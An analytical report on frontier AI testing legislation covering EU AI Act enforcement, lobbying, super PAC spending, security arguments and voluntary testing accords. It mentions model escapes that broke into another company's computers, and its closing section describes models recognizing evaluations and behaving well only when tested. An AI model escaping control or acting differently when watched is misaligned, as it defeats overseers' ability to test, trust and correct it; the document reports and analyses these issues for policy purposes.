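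In September a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

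Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

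#### The exemption for research and testing

The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told journalists that the law might therefore not cover the escapes. People familiar with the Commission's plans suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

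The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the act defines as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. An accidental escape hardly fits that definition, even if the model breaks into another company's computers. The Commission would have a better case if it could show that the same weaknesses affected models the companies were already selling in Europe, since the duty to assess and reduce risks plainly covers those.

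If the lawyers are right, the act is weakest before a model's release. This stage is dangerous because developers know least about their newest model then and often test it with its safeguards removed. SB 53 partly covers this stage, since its risk assessments extend to models that developers use only internally.

#### Staff and independent checks

The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare reported that Pour Demain, a think tank that supports stricter oversight, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

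Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party group as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also summarizes a New York Times investigation that found limited money and staff had hampered enforcement. The Commission has started to address this. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen announced a program to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, which the Commission aims to have running by 2027.

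Until then, the Commission depends heavily on what developers report. Pour Demain and two other groups complained in a November open letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers if the answers to its questions were inadequate.

### A narrower duty that is still binding

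Supporters of testing can reasonably count the AI Act as a success. Its duty to test survived even though the three largest member states opposed binding rules for models in 2023 and European companies asked for a pause in 2025. The Act's testing rules cover more models than California's law does, carry much higher fines and let a public authority run its own tests. If the three governments had got their way, the Commission could not have demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 under threat of a fine.

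Parliament still gave up a lot. The testing duties don't cover most models, but the largest models probably account for most of the catastrophic risk, so this concession may have reduced safety only slightly. Removing independent experts from the act itself matters more. Outside evaluation now depends on a voluntary code with two exceptions, or on an office with a few dozen evaluators. Legislators in California and New York also gave up independent audits but, unlike the EU, didn't give a government agency the power to test models itself.

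By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine, a recall or a completed evaluation of a model under the act. Four months is a short time for a new regulator to finish a case against a large company, so the lack of action is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be. A formal investigation of the summer's incidents would be a better test, because the Commission would have to decide whether the act covers a model that causes harm before its developer releases it.

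## What industry pressure does and how much it explains

Technology trade associations have opposed frontier testing bills that became law as well as bills that failed, so their opposition alone cannot explain the failures. Two theories from political economy help predict when business pressure should matter most.

### Olson and Culpepper

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. If a campaign succeeds, members who did nothing benefit as much as those who paid for it, so each person in a large group is tempted to leave the work to others. But one member of a small group may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign alone.

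Suppose a testing bill would cost each of five developers $20 million and be worth $1 to each of 340 million Americans. Its benefits ($340 million) would exceed its costs ($100 million). But a developer that could cut the bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points with $1 million of lobbying would save itself $2 million on average. A citizen who gave $10 to the bill's supporters would lose $9 even if the gift guaranteed that the bill passed.

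Olson's theory predicts that a testing bill will face a few well-funded opponents while the public mostly stays uninvolved, and that opposition will grow with the cost of the bill's duties. The theory less easily explains why nearly 50 organizations supported California's SB 53. Olson argued that some groups form for other reasons and lobby as a by-product. A union, for example, recruits members to bargain over wages and can then use its staff to support an AI bill.

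Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist, studied rules on corporate takeovers in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He found that managers usually got their way when voters took little interest, because politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise and small working groups made many of the decisions. Once an issue became prominent, politicians had to think about votes, and business lost much of its advantage.

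Testing bills should therefore do better after an alarming event, but even then companies should get their way most often on details that few voters follow, such as whether the theft of a model counts as a reportable incident. The Senate talks of September 2026 fit the theory only partly, since they stalled despite the public alarm.

### Lobbyists and the text of bills

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, gives the broadest count of AI lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles and found 3,570 lobbyists who worked on these issues in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, based on a total from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. Companies and their associations accounted for 82% of the lobbying activity. The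 U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but a count of lobbyists cannot show that, because it treats a hospital lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same as someone who spent the year fighting audits.

Spending figures have a similar problem, because companies report one total for all subjects. In the second quarter of 2026, according to the campaign group Issue One, the largest AI companies reported these amounts:

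| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23% more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Some of the growth comes from Anthropic, which wants testing requirements. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that AI safety standards were among the subjects it lobbied on.

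Lobbyists offer legislators information as well as pressure. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that regulators need more detailed knowledge as rules become more prescriptive and the industry becomes more complex. Developers have most of that knowledge about frontier models. A legislator with a small staff may welcome a definition drafted by a company, which may be both accurate and convenient for the company.

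This kind of help matters most when lawmakers leave the details until later, as EU legislators did with the Code of Practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says they did so because they had added general-purpose AI to the act so late.

#### Trade associations and start-ups

An association solves part of Olson's problem by sharing the cost of a campaign among its members. It also lets a company oppose a bill without saying so publicly. The listed opponents of SB 53, for example, were all associations.

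Industry associations often argue on behalf of start-ups, which attract more sympathy than Google or Meta. Some of these bills could affect start-ups. SB 1047 could have covered a company that spent more than $10 million modifying someone else's model, and start-ups that rely on open models would suffer if developers stopped publishing them. But the argument is weak against SB 53, because the California associations objected to its exemption for smaller developers.

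#### Threats to withdraw products

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The European Parliament still voted the next month for obligations for foundation models.

A company's threat to leave a market is believable only if complying would cost more than the market is worth. A requirement to publish test results is unlikely to cost that much in a market as large as the EU or California. Moving a headquarters out of California would not exempt a company if the law covers models sold there. But officials may worry about losing investment even if no company threatens to leave, as Connecticut's administration did when it called the state too small to regulate first.

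### The super PACs of 2026

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculated in September that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to related groups that need not name their donors. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. The donors were copying the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake spent heavily in 2024 to reward allies and defeat critics.

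Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025. It advocates light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network supports Democrats through one committee, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission.

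Public First, its main rival, wants stronger safeguards and also has a committee for each party. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The nonprofit can still use that money for other work, which frees up other donations for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to Public First.

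Meta set up its own operation and pledged $65 million to four super PACs. It took back $25 million that summer, according to a New York Times report cited in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments".

#### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. In all, outside groups spent more than $40 million, the most in any House primary that year. Bores finished second to another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

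The result is poor evidence that Leading the Future's money decided the race, since Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin sided with Bores in the dispute, and the $15 million from Bores's supporters probably helped too.

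The attack did not produce an opponent of testing laws, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may still have wanted to warn other legislators against sponsoring such bills. If so, the warning did not deter everyone. The Massachusetts Senate passed its rules on independent evaluations a month later, and Illinois's governor signed an audit law. But legislators who quietly decided not to sponsor a bill would leave no public record.

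Super PACs can also avoid the subject of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an American Mission ad that promoted a Republican candidate as a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI. The candidate knows who paid for the ad, but voters learn nothing from it about the candidate's position on AI, which can keep the issue quiet in Culpepper's sense.

#### The general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, Sledge found, and about 40% of it went to the Bores race. They were more cautious in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

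| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), by American Mission and a group that supports data centers | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), by Leading the Future | Flint conceded |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), by Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), by Public First | Moskowitz won |
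| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), by Public First | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, by Public First | Marques lost in November |

The Colorado and Alabama figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, and the others come from Sataua. White gives a lower figure for South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million.

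The losses do not prove that AI money backfired. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who supported them. But Graham's opponent did use the money against her by calling her "Data Center Darline".

Overall win rates are not much help in judging super PACs' influence, because super PACs often support candidates who are nearly certain to win. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

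Technology companies did much better in California's legislative races. At least nine Democrats with business support won seats, and almost all the candidates favored by the new technology-funded committees succeeded, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Meta and Google provided most of the money for one committee, California Leads, which spent $17 million. In one Assembly primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million to promote Mark Pulido and attack Ada Briceño, a labor leader who had led in her own polling.

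This fits Culpepper's theory, because few voters follow legislative races closely and advertising can introduce a candidate to most of them. It may matter more for testing laws than the results in Congress, since California's legislature has passed two such bills. But the winners had not yet voted on a testing bill, and the donors had different goals. Cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, a main funder of the other large committee, Grow California, also paid for a super PAC that White places on the AI safety side.

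### What developers stood to gain

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's $40 million shows that this is an exaggeration, and the developers have also taken different positions on individual measures:

| Developer | Supported or accepted | Opposed or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 53, Massachusetts's independent evaluations, the EU code | – |
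| OpenAI | Audits under the federal FRONTIER Act, the EU code | SB 1047, Massachusetts's independent evaluations |
| Google | The EU code | SB 1047, Massachusetts's independent evaluations |
| Meta | – | SB 1047, the EU code |

Each position makes commercial sense. SB 53 mainly required Anthropic's competitors to do what Anthropic already did. OpenAI could gain from a federal law that replaced differing state rules, even if the law required audits. Meta had published the parameters of its leading models in 2024, and SB 1047 could have made it responsible for some risks from other people's changes to those models. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, which funds many startups, have reason to oppose rules that might later apply to those startups.

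These interests do not show that anyone was insincere, because a company can expect to profit from a rule and also believe that the rule would prevent a disaster. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal is harder to explain by profit alone, because outside evaluators would examine its models at least three times a year.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or some firms in it, shapes rules for its own benefit. Some critics of testing laws say that large developers use safety to keep out competitors. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026), a Washington Examiner column, calls big business "the father of the regulations". *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, making the general argument: "You get a benefit from regulation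 because it hinders your competitors."

Fixed costs make this plausible. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $500 million spends 1%. A licensing requirement would be a greater obstacle, since a new company could not start selling until officials approved its model.

Amodei replied to similar accusations in October 2025 by pointing out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. This is a good answer on start-ups, because a company that wanted to keep them out would have asked for a low threshold or none. It does not fully answer the charge about larger rivals, because a developer just above the threshold still spends a bigger share of its revenue on compliance than the market leaders do.

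A second reply comes from *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator and takes the danger of capture seriously. It nevertheless finds that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to protect themselves from competition. Most of the large developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, fit that pattern by opposing SB 1047, even if the bill would have given them a valuable advantage over smaller rivals.

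The charge of capture is more convincing when a company tries to replace a strict duty with one it already meets. The result can look like regulation while changing little, and it can make legislators less willing to return to the subject. Large developers could therefore benefit from a nearly empty disclosure law, but they could also benefit from a strict licensing law that smaller firms struggle to meet. Critics need to say which problem they mean, because the licensing law calls for lighter duties on small firms, while the disclosure law calls for heavier duties on large ones.

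### Measuring influence

Companies lobby hardest against the bills that threaten them most, and those bills may be unpopular for other reasons, so a low pass rate among them doesn't by itself show that lobbying works. Suppose 5% of 100 strict bills pass and 20% of 100 light bills pass, and companies lobby against 80 of the strict bills and 20 of the light ones. If lobbying has no effect, so that bills of each type pass at the same rate with or without it, 8 of the 100 bills that companies lobbied against would pass, compared with 17 of the other 100.

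| | Strict bills | Light bills | Expected to pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbied against | 80 | 20 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8% |
| Not lobbied against | 20 | 80 | 1 + 16 = 17 | 17% |

The bills that companies fought pass less than half as often as the others, so lobbying looks effective even though it changed nothing. The same comparison can make effective lobbying look useless if companies spend most against popular bills that would otherwise pass easily.

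Comparing drafts with lobbyists' requests gives better evidence. A researcher would list what each group asked for and when, then check which requests appear in the next draft. Requests that only one side made are the most informative, as are unusual phrases that legislators copied. The researcher also has to count the requests that legislators refused.

California business groups got two of the five things they wanted in SB 53: less detailed safety frameworks and summaries in model reports. This is some evidence of industry influence, but the governor's office also negotiated over the bill and may have wanted the same two changes anyway.

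*Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) matches lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches and with amendments drawn from a set of 104,996, covering 347 laws. This method can identify members whose positions resemble a group's, but it cannot show whether the group persuaded them or they agreed with it anyway. The amendments also predate the AI Act.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence that people send to US federal agencies about AI rules. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates and other unsuitable files. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against 101 documents they had labeled by hand.

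Tran and colleagues found that, among public comments of equal length, those from businesses offered less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information and dominate agencies through public comments alone. But the study provides little evidence about private meetings, and it measured what people sent to agencies, not whether those comments changed regulators' minds.

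Evidence from other federal rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite research by Susan Yackee and others finding that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love's analysis of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, in which agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of their references to comments. Agencies often mentioned comments only to reject them, perhaps to protect a rule from a later lawsuit.

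None of these studies measures how lobbying affected a frontier testing bill, and there are too few bills for a statistical study to be easy. Comparing two California bills gives a rough idea of the effect. Industry groups opposed both SB 1047 and the much milder SB 53, but Newsom signed only the second. Industry pressure probably affected what the law required more than whether California passed one.

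Industry pressure explains less where other actors had their own reasons to stop a bill. The White House opposed Utah's HB 286, and British ministers shelved their bill partly to stay aligned with the US government. Companies may have influenced those decisions in private, but the public record does not show how much.

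## Arguments from national security and the offer of voluntary testing

Politicians who oppose testing laws often appeal to national security rather than to the cost for companies. Some argue that testing would slow American developers and help China. Others say that security is a job for the national government rather than the states, or that a country that legislates alone will lose access to foreign models. Supporters of testing also appeal to security. The British and American governments have both offered voluntary testing instead of a law.

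### Delay and competition with China

House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning about China concerned a halt to AI development, but a milder version of the argument applies to delays. The most capable models can find weaknesses in computer systems, so a lead of a few months could matter in a crisis. A law that delays every American model would therefore help China if Chinese developers face no similar requirement. RAND, an American think tank, likewise warns that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation and harm US competitiveness.

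The strength of this argument depends on how long a bill makes developers wait. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Utah's HB 286 set no waiting period. Developers must spend staff time on documents but can release a model as soon as the required ones are ready. Senator Warner's bill, which Ted Cruz blocked, is the clearest exception, because it would have given a federal board 45 days with each model before release.

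Even that delay would not grow with each new model, because a developer could work on the next model while the board tested the current one. It could also use the unreleased model in its own research. If an American developer were six months ahead of its Chinese rival, a 45-day wait would cut its lead in public products to about four and a half months. The lead would shrink further only if testing took people or computing power away from new models.

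Some testing bills would also help protect an American lead. A foreign government that stole a model's weights would immediately have what its own developers might need months to build. SB 1047's security rules would have made such a theft harder.

### Security as a federal responsibility

Utah's House Speaker, Mike Schultz, sympathized with the White House's concern that a state might interfere in national security, and OpenAI had made a similar argument against SB 1047. There are good reasons for this concern. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may take classified knowledge that national governments have but state agencies generally lack. A state office that collected detailed results of such tests would also be a tempting target for foreign spies.

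But the state bills required little of this. In California, New York and Utah, legislators left the testing to developers and let them withhold sensitive details from publication. The objection applies more to the Massachusetts proposal, because outside evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk. They might miss a danger that a government expert would recognize, or publish something useful to an attacker. The proposal reduces the second risk by letting developers impose security rules on evaluators.

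The argument also supports passing a federal testing law rather than having no law. At the end of 2026, the federal government was testing models for security risks, but under voluntary agreements.

### Metreweli and Reynolds

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, made a security case for testing at the Doha Forum on December 5, 2026. She warned that increasingly autonomous tools, arriving amid international tension, could bring "unprecedented danger" (*Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*). *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that MI6 was tracking the possibility that AI would speed up access to chemical and biological weapons or help attacks on critical infrastructure.

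Metreweli asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, as Lin (2026) reported in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*. She also wanted them to give defenders priority when a model has serious offensive abilities, and to keep a human at the point of decision. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said. This is true of open models, but a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, although it cannot undo harm that users have already caused.

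Metreweli compared AI testing with safety assessments in aviation and drug development, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The law requires those assessments, but she addressed her request to developers, so a voluntary system could in principle satisfy it.

The next day Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He worried that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said that no country could pass such a law on its own. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

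Reynolds had a serious point, because Britain buys most of its advanced AI from foreign companies and needs the newest models to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do. A developer that disliked a British law could release its models in Britain late or not at all, which would weaken the country's defenses. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Without that access, Britain would know less about the danger those models pose.

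The leading American developers still sell in the European Union under the AI Act, so a general withdrawal from Britain is unlikely. But Britain is a smaller market, and a developer would lose less by leaving it. Meta did keep a new model out of the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, although that dispute was largely about personal data. Britain could reduce the risk by accepting the tests and documents that developers already prepare for the EU. Labour MP Liam Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

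The government's own conduct also weakens the argument. In October, ministers asked for a legal power that might let them inspect foreign AI companies, which they had little reason to do if they thought any legal power would drive developers away.

The risk that the institute would lose its early access is harder to dismiss. Suppose it now sees 90% of important models before release. A law would raise this to 100% if developers stayed in Britain and reduce it to zero if they all left. Judged by access alone, the law would be worth passing only if the chance of their leaving were below 10%. If the institute now saw only half of the models, that threshold would rise to 50%. Reynolds's case therefore depends on how reliable voluntary access is.

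Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to address the risks through international agreement, using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" with common technical standards and independent verification. If the United States and China both joined, a developer could not avoid the rules by leaving Britain. But negotiations may take years or fail, and Burnham has kept open the option of introducing British protections before they finish.

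It is hard to tell how many votes security arguments change, because people may use them to support positions they already hold. A politician who dislikes a bill's cost may prefer to talk about China, and someone who already supports testing may welcome an MI6 chief's endorsement. A survey could measure the arguments' effect by showing the same bill to two random groups of legislators or voters, with the security argument included for one group. The January poll on Utah's HB 286 asked about support for the bill's provisions, so it did not measure this effect.

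### How a promise can replace a law

Narayan, the AI minister, said in autumn 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A voluntary agreement makes this position easier to defend, because a bill then has to improve on what companies have already promised.

Tsebelis's theory shows how much difference this can make. The governor in the earlier example, whose ideal point is 1.2, preferred a law requiring published frameworks (1) or published test results (2) to no duty (0). If developers promise to publish frameworks and the governor trusts them fully, the status quo moves to 1. That is only 0.2 from the governor's ideal, so the governor will accept nothing above 1.4 and the test-results law fails. If the governor trusts the promise only halfway and puts the status quo at 0.5, the limit is 1.9. A law on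 frameworks can then pass again, but a law on test results still cannot.

The Next Web described one set of American testing agreements as partly a way for companies to show cooperation before it became compulsory. But voluntary testing can also make a law easier to pass, since companies that already test their models have less reason to fight a requirement to do so. Senator Hawley's bill, for example, would build on the administration's informal tests.

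### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and AI executives signed a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name as signatories Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Among other steps, each company promised to:

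- set up "robust internal controls";
- work with an independent outside auditor, who would assess whether the controls were effective;
- create a committee of its board to review reports from internal and outside auditors.

An outside audit is more than SB 53 requires. But under these terms the auditor judges the company's own controls, and its board considers the findings. A statute could require the company to publish a summary of the findings, as the Massachusetts proposal would, or let an attorney general act on them.

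Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). He said he would name someone to oversee it, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported plans for a ten-person board.

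A company that broke its promise would risk bad publicity and the president's anger. The president's anger could matter to a company with federal contracts, but a president can overlook a violation by a company he favors.

The signatories wrote that it might make sense "over time" to codify the steps in law. They signed on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill and news came that the Senate's talks had stalled. The accord gave opponents of a statute something to cite, though it did not cause the senators' disagreements, which were weeks old. Johnson, who also favored self-regulation, attended the White House meeting.

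### Access agreements and their limits

Government testers get access to unreleased models through separate agreements with each developer. The US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

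In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. It also says every major American frontier developer was taking part, but the five companies it names do not include Meta. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* calls the move to pre-release testing a sharp reversal of the White House's earlier hands-off policy.

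Meta joined talks on a separate White House framework for voluntary reviews, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group, only the participating companies would see the framework's details. Without those details, outsiders could not check whether a company had kept its promises.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on November 18 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, examined Britain's agreements. Byrne chairs the committee, and seven of its 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party. The committee praised the AI Security Institute's work but found that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about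 a model's safety.

Disagreement between the institute and the developer may be the most serious of these problems. Even an institute with perfect access could find a dangerous ability and report it to the developer, who could then release the model anyway.

The committee listed ten gaps in British rules, including no legal power to access models and no requirement for independent checks of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, or incident reports. Laws to fill these four gaps could be modest testing requirements. A power to restrict or halt a model's use, which the committee also said was missing, would go further.

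The committee supported Reynolds on one point, acknowledging that most of the developers of the most advanced models are American or Chinese and beyond Britain's jurisdiction. But it wanted domestic laws and an international convention together, while Reynolds treated the need for international action as a reason not to legislate at home.

### Whether developers have kept their promises

Voluntary testing had a mixed early record. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Tech Policy Press reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after release, but it was unclear whether the company had given the British institute access before then. Computer Weekly cited reports that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models.

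In a 2024 statement republished by WiredGov, the Commons science committee responded by asking the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. Naming would have given companies a reason to comply without a new statute. But it would have worked poorly if a company and the institute disagreed about what the promise covered. The institute might also have hesitated to criticize a company whose next model it wanted to see.

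Access appears to have improved since then. Westminster Brief reported that a British minister told Parliament the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released models, including Anthropic on its Mythos model. "Engaged" could mean anything from a conversation to weeks of testing. In October 2026, Narayan said ministers had spent weeks negotiating to keep their access, which suggests that they did not take it for granted.

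Developers have a better record of publishing safety frameworks, which many of them promised to do at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists frameworks from 12 developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. It is much harder to check whether a company follows its framework than whether it has published one. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (September 2025) reported that civil society groups were concerned that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by releasing models in a new way.

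### The case for voluntary testing

Voluntary testing has advantages. A developer and an institute can change their methods in weeks when a new danger appears, whereas Wiener needed most of 2025 to pass SB 53. Developers also know their own systems best. The AI Security Institute says its evaluations benefited from the access Anthropic and OpenAI gave it, including to non-public tools and details of safeguards. A company may share less with a regulator that could use the information to fine it.

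Confidentiality also matters for security, because a published report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. A willing company can offer more than most bills would require. Lin reports that in October 2026 Anthropic let six METR researchers see roughly what its in-house risk assessors see. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing what it finds, but it can make METR leave out customer data and details of how a model is built.

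A law can keep many of the advantages of voluntary testing. Legislators can protect confidential information, as California's did for assessments of internal use, and let an expert body update the tests. They can also leave voluntary cooperation in place and add a legal power to use when a company refuses, as the EU has done.

A voluntary system cannot make a developer take part, and those that refuse may have the most to hide. Competition also discourages participation, since a company that waits for test results may lose customers to one that does not wait. RAND cites competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation is enough.

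Developers may keep voluntary promises partly to avoid being compelled by law. If so, a minister who rules out legislation gives them less reason to continue. In a September 2026 letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That was a better negotiating position than the one Reynolds took in December.

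## Objections to the bills on their merits

A bill can also fail on its merits. Opponents have argued that AI tests are too unreliable to write into law, that small firms would bear the cost, that state rules conflict, that developers cannot control what people do with open models, and that forced disclosure violates free speech. Some supporters of regulation complain that disclosure laws are too weak to be worth defending.

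### Unreliable tests

A test reveals little about a model that behaves well only when it recognizes the test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognize tests of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and often identified their precise purpose. More recently, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include two researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, states that frontier models can often recognize when they are being evaluated.

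Suppose a model would act dangerously in 10% of real situations of a certain kind. If it recognizes 60% of the tests and behaves well in those, testers will see the dangerous behavior in only 4% of tests (0.4 × 10%). Results also vary with method, since a tester who gives a model more tools or attempts may find abilities that a quicker test misses.

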